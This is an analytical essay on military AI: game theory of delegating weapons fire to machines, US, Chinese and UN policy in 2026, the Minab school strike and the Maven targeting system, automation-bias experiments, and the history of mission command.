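A government could avoid much of the danger of a flash war by requiring a person to approve every shot. The usual objection is that its rivals won't do the same. If Red lets its weapons fire without human approval and Blue doesn't, Red shoots first, so Blue has to remove human approval too. Red can predict this, which gives it a reason to remove approval sooner. On this argument, both sides end up with autonomous forces even if neither government wants them.

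John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, described where the pressure to delegate might lead in *On Hyperwar* (2017). They used "hyperwar" to mean conflict in which people take almost no part in the OODA loop. Commentators use the term, but it is not official American doctrine, and Husain had a business interest in the idea.

### Two versions of the contest

The argument depends on how each government ranks four outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and Blue's number comes first. The usual version assumes that each side would most like to be the only one that delegates.

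| | Red keeps human approval | Red delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blue delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Blue does better by delegating, whether or not Red does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Red holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if Red delegates. The same is true for Red, so both delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A trustworthy promise of restraint from Red wouldn't help, because Blue would still get more by delegating.

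Now suppose each government prefers shared restraint, perhaps because it fears an accidental war more than it values a head start.

| | Red keeps human approval | Red delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps human approval | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Blue delegates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which Blue's best choice depends on what Red does. Both can safely hold back from delegating if each trusts the other to do the same, but either will delegate if it expects the other to.

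If the numbers measure amounts rather than just a ranking, they can also be used to calculate how much Blue needs to trust Red. Let *r* be the probability that Red keeps human approval. Keeping approval is worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*) to Blue, and delegating is worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), so keeping approval is better if *r* is above 50%. But if Blue would lose a fleet by being the only one to keep approval, that outcome might be worth −5 instead of 1, and *r* would have to be above 87.5%.

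Evidence about the other side's weapons can therefore sustain restraint in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, governments have to change the payoffs, for example by shortening the head start from delegating first. If the payoffs are yearly, a government that delegates alone gains 1 a year compared with shared restraint, but loses 1 a year once its rival has followed. In a ten-year rivalry where the rival catches up after two years, it gains 2 and then loses 8. But if it sets its weapons to automatic at the start of a week-long war, the rival may have no time to follow. Fear of being copied may discourage a government from building such weapons, but it does little to stop a government that already has them from setting them to automatic.

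### Missile defence, cyber defence and attack

Missile defence fits neither game very well. A ship's automatic gun does no harm to a rival that isn't attacking, so each side benefits from having one whatever the other does. Both navies may even be safer if both have such guns. The main danger is to harmless aircraft, and a government can reduce that danger through its own rules, without any agreement with its rivals. Defences can still worry a rival if they're good enough to protect an attacker from retaliation.

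Cyber defence is similar as long as the software only blocks intruders and repairs its own network. Automatic counter-attacks are different, because the computer that seems to be attacking may be a hospital's computer that the real attacker has hijacked. Governments might all prefer to avoid such mistakes, which would make this an assurance game, where each side holds back if it trusts the others to do the same. But they can't see each other's software, so they have little reason for that trust.

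The incentive to delegate offensive strikes to machines depends on whether the countries are already at war. Russia and Ukraine are, so a mistaken strike can't start a war between them, and a drone that can continue its mission after losing its radio link gives its side an immediate advantage. Their situation is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Two nuclear powers at peace have much more to lose from a mistaken strike, so shared restraint is probably best for both. However, they may buy the same drones for use in peace and war, and each may misjudge the other's preferences. If one country would prefer to delegate while the other holds back, the other gains nothing from its restraint.

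### Is the faster side better off?

The case for removing human approval is strong when waiting for it makes success impossible. A navy that insists on careful approval may lose a ship to a missile that leaves eight seconds to decide. Jamming can stop an operator from approving anything, and a large enough attack can overwhelm any number of operators. People also make fatal mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did despite having accurate data on their screens. A government that refuses to delegate in these cases may lose its own sailors without protecting anyone else.

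The argument is weaker in assuming that delegation works. A system that quickly attacks the wrong thing gives no advantage, and an enemy who learns to fool it can make its speed a liability. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the enemy fools a delegated force with probability *d*, and a fooled force gets 0. Delegating alone then yields an expected 4(1 − *d*), which is less than the 3 from shared restraint if *d* is above 25%. Delegating against a rival who has also delegated yields 2(1 − *d*), which is less than the 1 from restraint against that rival if *d* is above 50%.

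If the chance of being fooled, *d*, is between 25% and 50%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Above 50%, Blue should keep human approval whatever Red does. The calculation leaves out the slower side's gain when the faster side makes a mistake. Including it would strengthen the case for restraint. In practice, neither government knows *d*, because its enemy will save its best tricks for the war.

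Blue could also use decoys, spread its forces out or hide the weapons it needs for retaliation. These measures reduce the value of Red's speed without requiring Blue to match it.

### What the United States and China have written

American policy in 2026 favours speed. A Pentagon memo in January committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In his AI strategy that month, Hegseth treated military AI as a race and judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. That judgement is reasonable for software that summarises reports, where somebody can correct a mistake, but much less convincing for a weapon that fires without approval.

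Buying weapons faster also does not necessarily mean letting them fire faster. In September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that his order sped up equipment approval, with legal reviews of weapons in ten days, but did not change the rules for using the equipment.

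In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI in national security, but also to make sure people could monitor and correct it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. In China, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the order as an instruction to accelerate military AI. A rival that notices mainly the acceleration has less reason to limit its own military AI.

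The American controls are also uneven in practice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. KJZZ reports that the office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

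Chinese officers have made a similar argument for speed. Elsa Kania translated and analysed their writing in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, warned that those who failed to disrupt would be disrupted. Chen Hanghui of the army's command college expected a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind could no longer keep up with combat and commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines.

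Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) found that other Chinese experts worried about losing control and about AI's effect on strategic stability, including the risk of escalation. These writings show that the debate exists, but they are several years old and don't establish what Chinese commanders may delegate in 2026.

In a 2018 position paper to the United Nations (UN), China also listed five features of weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, work with no human involvement from start to finish, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. The definition addresses the fear of losing control but would permit almost any weapon a competent army might want.

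### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires appropriate human judgement, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. The exemptions broadly separate defence from attack, so the review applies mainly to weapons whose speed is harder to justify.

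The review can slow delegation but doesn't forbid it, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that other policies governed them.

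Another gap is software that prepares an attack. One program might find a target, another rank it and a third assign a drone, yet none of them would be an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

Trump's order of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the short timetable and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Annual reviews could keep the rules current, but they also give every administration a regular opportunity to loosen them.

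Congress could make some of the limits harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require operators to be able to supervise, stop and manually control these weapons. The military would also have to keep records of how each system selected targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress.

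Suppliers have had trouble setting limits of their own. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Liang describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". Trump's order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off a system the military depends on.

The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the new Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

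### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block a rule. This benefits a government that wants to keep the option of delegating decisions to machines unilaterally.

Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States preferred to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines, and that Russia and Israel were also likely to oppose binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress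 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also quotes campaigners who saw it as another two-year delay. Both views have some basis. The countries agreed to write something after more than a decade of discussion, but none accepted a new limit on its weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could probably satisfy those rules, so the proposal needn't leave ships defenceless. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that governments don't agree on a definition of these weapons. National policies are also worded flexibly. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares the American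 wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight", and both let the government decide what is appropriate.

The countries that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, and the United States never joined the resulting treaty. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A treaty among most of them could make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but it would do little to reassure Blue about Red if Red hadn't signed.

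### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This looks like an assurance game, since neither country gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war and its mistake could destroy both.

Their statement is short, and no inspection system backs it. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not how far leaders may rely on AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. A president with six minutes to respond to a missile warning formally controls the decision, but the software that produced the warning may have largely determined it.

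American policy has become less clear since then. Guidance accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 order rescinded both. The order doesn't show that anyone plans to automate a launch, and other policies may still prevent it. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

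### Pauses, keep-out zones and warnings

Some proposals would slow a clash without banning any weapon. For example, two governments might agree that after ten shots in a minute, their automatic weapons will pause attacks for five minutes but continue to intercept incoming missiles.

Each side could see whether the shooting had stopped, but not whether the other was using the pause to reload or move into a better position. The pause would also have to last longer than the longest likely missile flight. A missile travelling 100 km at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes, so one fired before a shorter pause could land after it ended and look like a new attack.

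A government can also limit its own side of the exchange. In the earlier example of escalating fire, each round trip multiplied the shooting by 1.2. If Blue cut its response from 1.5 shots to 1.2 for each one it detected, the multiplier would fall to 0.96 and the exchange would slowly die out. Blue can do this without inspecting Red, but it has to guess how strongly Red responds. A fixed cap on attacks made without human approval is more reliable, because it limits Blue's fire whatever Red's software does.

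Keep-out zones, which are closed to automated forces, gain time by keeping those forces apart. Horowitz and Scharre included them among their proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021). A zone must be as wide as the weapon's speed multiplied by the warning time people need. Five minutes' warning requires about 8 km against a drone flying at 100 km/h, 50 km against one at 600 km/h, and 270 km against a missile at 900 metres per second. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km across at its narrowest, so a zone there could give five minutes' warning of these drones but not of the missile.

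Radar and satellites can help check whether large drones are staying out of a zone, but they can't show whether a drone is in automatic mode. A zone that banned only autonomous weapons would therefore be very hard to police. Banning all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, but both sides would also have to give up using remotely piloted ones there. Small drones could still enter unnoticed, and countries with rival claims to an area may refuse any boundary that seems to concede it.

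Notification rules would require a government to announce exercises, tests or malfunctions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, and a similar rule could cover large drone exercises. The other side could check the date, place and rough number of drones, but not what their software was allowed to do. A navy may also refuse to announce that its ships are in automatic mode, since an enemy would then know when to try to trick them.

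After an accident, the two governments need a way to talk. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. The channel helps only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Even an immediate answer would come too late to stop an exchange that lasts one minute, though it might prevent another.

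A country also can't use the channel to prove that its explanation is true. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. A weapon would record its sensor data and the operator's orders for each attack, then compute a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The government would give the code to an international body and keep the record secret. If another country later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

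Records like these could help a government show that a strike was a malfunction, but they would also reveal something about how its weapon works. They can't expose a strike that inspectors never hear about, or a record that was false from the start. Even an accurate record of an operator's approval wouldn't show whether the operator had understood the target or simply pressed the button.

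## What human approval is worth at high speed

A person who approves strikes protects civilians only if they would refuse a bad one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to control decisions made with AI. The worry extends to decision-support systems such as Maven, where a person formally makes every final choice.

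### What an approver needs

For approval to count, the approver needs time, independent information, competence and the power to refuse.

*Time* means enough time to examine the evidence and still stop the weapon. A glance may be enough for a runway that has been in the same place for forty years, but a building in a town may take 20 minutes or more because somebody has to find out who uses it.

*Independent information* is evidence that could show that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose five people check a target and each misses one error in five. If they work from different evidence, all five will miss a given error about three times in 10,000. If they all read the same database entry, they may all miss it one time in five, in which case four of the checks add nothing.

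*Competence* requires understanding both the target and the software. The approver must be able to tell a barracks from a school in a satellite picture, and must know which mistakes the software checks for and which it doesn't.

*The power to refuse* means that an officer's refusal stops the strike and doesn't ruin the officer's career. If officers have to justify every refusal to a general but can approve without explanation, they will approve most targets.

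All four of these are necessary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, for example, could have held fire but had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

An armed force could test whether the conditions hold by slipping known errors into the list during exercises, much as airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray screens. Reviewers' approval has some value if they reject 40 of 50 planted errors, but is close to a formality if they reject only two. Counting refusals without planted errors isn't enough, because ten refusals in 1,000 could mean either a good list or careless reviewers.

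### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. The reporters interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously about an unpublished report, so outsiders can't check most of what they said.

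The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

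The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and didn't show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the walls were already visible from above. Either the images were older than reported or nobody recognised what they showed.

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said the demand left less time to finalise the target list.

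Central Command used Maven to assemble the target list. According to Summers's *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), the system also ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and rank targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old label, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

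Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence, though Bloomberg's sources couldn't explain why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. Palantir may well be right about its contract, but some people using its software were still relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

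Central Command also had a team to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews weren't compulsory, but they had become routine. The officials blamed the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of the planning.

A CNN report complicates this account. According to Straight Arrow News' summary, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the Pentagon's targeting databases contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders still approved some strikes on targets with flagged records. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

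Bloomberg's sources describe staff who trusted Maven to warn them about old data, while CNN's describe commanders who had warnings and went ahead. Both could be true, perhaps of different people, since an officer working in Maven may not have seen a warning stored in a database behind it. But the accounts call for different remedies. Better software could help if nobody saw a warning, but more warnings would do little if commanders saw one and overrode it.

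### What the inquiries have said

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the finding covers the Minab strike and a second strike, in Lamerd, that killed 22 people. The mission said that American forces hadn't taken every practicable step to check what the building was, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

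The Pentagon's own findings reached Central Command in April, as Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. It doesn't seem to have been published by early December, although both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release.

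The secrecy may have made later strikes more dangerous too. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews with the people involved, while other commanders who could have used the information were still choosing targets in Iran. A standard intelligence review, the third stage of damage assessment, hadn't started by early July. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and took so long because the failures went back years.

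### What speed caused at Minab

The school could have ended up on the target list in a slow campaign too, because its label had been wrong for years. Once it was on the list, the speed of the campaign left people fewer chances to notice the mistake.

| What went wrong | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The database still called the site a Guard facility | For about a decade | Poor record-keeping |
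| The analyst's note never reached that database | From 2019 | Unconnected systems |
| The civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one | Before the war | Staff cuts |
| Planners didn't ask the team to review the site | While planning the attack | A separate decision, perhaps made in haste |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | While planning the attack | Misunderstanding of the tool |
| Staff prepared target lists in minutes | While planning the attack | Speed, with an uncertain effect |
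| Commanders approved records marked as outdated, according to CNN | Shortly before the attack | Haste |

It is hard to say how much the faster list-making mattered. The work that Maven shortened included judging how well each target served the operation's aims, a different task from finding out what a building is used for. Staff could have spent hours on that judgement and still believed the building's label. But someone who spends hours on a list is also more likely to check a recent image and notice a football pitch.

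If CNN's sources are right, overriding the warnings was the clearest effect of haste. American forces had a military reason to hurry, since Iran would start shooting back as soon as the attack began. That was a strong reason to hit missile launchers quickly, but a weak one for hitting a building whose use nobody had recently confirmed. Leaving one doubtful building off a list of 1,000 would barely have reduced the attack, and American forces could have hit it a day later if a check had confirmed it was a valid target.

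The effect of the staff cuts is also uncertain. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the Pentagon's dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether a review would have raised questions about this site. A review had a fair chance of doing so, because these reviews map the civilians around a target, and anyone looking for civilians instead of the Guard could have seen the signs of a school.

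### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who never stopped could do three an hour, or 72 a day, so checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 14 such reviewers. Reviewers on eight-hour shifts could do 24 each, so 42 would be needed. The table shows how these numbers change with the length of the check.

| Check per target | Targets per reviewer in 24 hours | Reviewers for 1,000 a day, without pause | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
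|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4,320 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 72 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 42 | 125 |

If an imagery analyst, a lawyer and a civilian-harm adviser each need 20 minutes, the force needs the number of people shown in the last row of the table.

Staff review most targets before the first strike, sometimes years before, so a force doesn't need 42 reviewers on the opening day. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts and one after them, though it later got a few posts back. The same 333 hours of work would take ten people just over four working days and one person 42, or more than eight weeks.

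An early review can go out of date, as the record on Minab did. Planners can deal with this by checking each target again shortly before the attack. Five minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 83 hours, which six people could do in two eight-hour days. Five minutes is probably enough to compare a recent picture with the record and notice a new wall or a playground. The force would have to take the pictures first, and its satellites and drones may be busy.

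Six people for two days is very little for an operation of this size. If the figure is roughly right, Central Command could have rechecked the whole list without delaying the war, so the lack of a check at Minab seems to reflect priorities more than capacity.

Targets that turn up during the war are harder to check because no one can review them in advance. If 200 of a day's targets are new, checking each for 20 minutes takes 67 hours, which requires nine people on eight-hour shifts.

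### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. In a 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972, intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system suggested, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied this, saying that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

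In twenty seconds, a reviewer can read a name and look at a photograph but can't find out whether the intelligence about that person is right. At that pace, the reviewer gets through 180 names an hour. If one in ten were wrong, 18 of those people would be innocent, and the reviewer would have almost no way to tell which.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the results instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation.

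The army's denial and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the denial was about the rule and the officers described what they did. An army can require independent checks and still give its analysts so many names that they skip the checks. Logs of how long each approval took would settle much of the dispute, but the army hasn't published any.

Under Kahn and colleagues' explanation, people on the list could still be wrongly targeted. If commanders accept targets at 80% confidence, as many as a fifth of those targets could be misidentified even if the scores are accurate. A reviewer could spend an hour on each target and still approve the same people if the rules allow 80% confidence and the review finds nothing new.

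### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from a machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion because the ship's crew acted against correct data from their own system.

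In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment on these problems, involving 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft.

Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way. Automation bias followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding and people who know more judge theirs more accurately.

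In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who had also been to university and were 25 or younger. On the easier aircraft, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The researchers estimated that, when the AI was wrong, the public switched from their own answer to the AI's 18.2% of the time and cadets did so 8.3% of the time, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

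Cadets also paid more attention than members of the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Members of the public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing.

Skill may explain part of the gap. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, which supports their view that military education helps, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

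The result on algorithm aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They write that they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but their counts seem too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 trials, whether or not it contradicted them, and they counted 516.

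If the AI was right in about half of those, the 229 supposed rejections would make up nearly nine in ten of the cases where it was right. Most of these cadets had probably already chosen the right answer and kept it. The figures on automation bias don't have this problem, because a participant had to change an answer to be counted.

The experiment also differs from Minab in several ways. The cadets could check the advice against a picture, whereas the planners' database contained the wrong label and no sign of the school. The cadets were not under orders to identify a large number of aircraft by a deadline. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale data made an error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues point out that the test couldn't measure errors of that kind.

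More accurate software could make automation-bias errors more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a tool that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has agreed with 200 of the software's recommendations in a row has little reason to look closely at the next target.

### Using AI to check targets

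Software can also be used to look for mistakes. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

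Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a software check flags nine of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers could spend an hour on each of the roughly 59 flagged targets and finish in about 59 hours, compared with 333 hours for giving every target 20 minutes. Nine of the wrong targets would get three times as much review time, but the tenth would get none.

Reviewers could reduce that risk by also giving each unflagged target five minutes. This would bring the total to about 137 hours, less than half of the original 333. It only works if reviewers treat the missing flag as weak evidence, and people are bad at that when a tool is usually right.

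The check also has to use evidence that didn't produce the original mistake. Software that compared the Minab record with itself would have found a consistent description of a Guard facility. Public information, such as a school's own web page or a street map, is more useful because it comes from a different source. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so a school that an analyst removes from today's list can reappear on next month's.

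Summers goes further and argues that armed forces should use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. He thinks Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He also argues that allied governments should agree beforehand which judgements to leave to people. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still turn a neighbouring country against the war or split an alliance, and no fixed rule can determine when that harm is too great.

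If software collects the evidence, people could spend more of their time on that second judgement. This is attractive and technically possible, but it depends on how commanders use the hours they save.

### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour shift and needs 50 minutes to gather evidence on each target and ten minutes to judge it. AI then cuts the evidence-gathering to five minutes.

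| | Targets in eight hours | Minutes of judgement for each |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 10 |
| With AI, same number of targets | 8 | 55 |
| With AI, same time for judgement | 32 | 10 |
| With AI, under orders to clear 60 targets | 60 | 3 |

The software is equally good in the last three rows, but each target gets more than five times as much thought as before in one row and less than a third as much in another.

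Militaries tend to spend the time they save on deliberation when something other than planning time limits the number of strikes, such as a shortage of missiles, a lack of targets worth hitting, or rules that set a minimum time for each review. They tend to spend it on more strikes when weapons are plentiful, the target list is long, and a commander has a deadline or wants a high strike count. The first day of the war with Iran was close to the second situation, which helps explain why a faster planning tool didn't produce more careful planning.

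An employer can also use the saved time to cut staff. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which draws on his article, the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection went from 40 people to nine during 2025. Service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilians around a target. The assessments may be quicker, but there are fewer people left who would recognise a mistake in them.

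A minimum review time is the most direct way to keep some of the saved hours for judgement. If every target required 30 minutes of judgement, the reviewer in the table could clear 13 in a shift, however many the commander wanted, which is still more than the eight possible before AI. The rule would be too slow for a launcher about to fire, so a force would have to allow exceptions for urgent targets. Commanders with a deadline would then have a reason to call an ordinary building urgent, so someone outside their command would need to count how often they did.

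## Mission command when machines carry out the orders

By the nineteenth century, European armies were too large and spread out for one general to watch, and a message could take hours to reach the front. The Prussian army responded by telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. Western armies now call this mission command, and some officers and researchers want to apply it to machines that act too fast for anyone to supervise.

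### An answer to slow messages

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 (which the manual misdates to 1809). Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and Helmuth von Moltke saw that officers on the battlefield often understood the fighting better than the general staff did. Under the new approach, a superior gave an officer a goal, a deadline and resources, and expected him to adapt to what he saw, even if this broke earlier instructions. Prussia practised this approach in its wars against Denmark, Austria and France, and the German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888.

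The German name, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission-type tactics", began as an insult, according to Small Wars Journal. Prussian officers came to think that a mistake was better than hesitation in battle. Another article in Small Wars Journal quotes Moltke's instructions of 1869: "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." The American tradition came from more scattered sources, according to War on the Rocks, but the US Army's regulations of 1905 already instructed officers to stress the object of an order and leave the means open.

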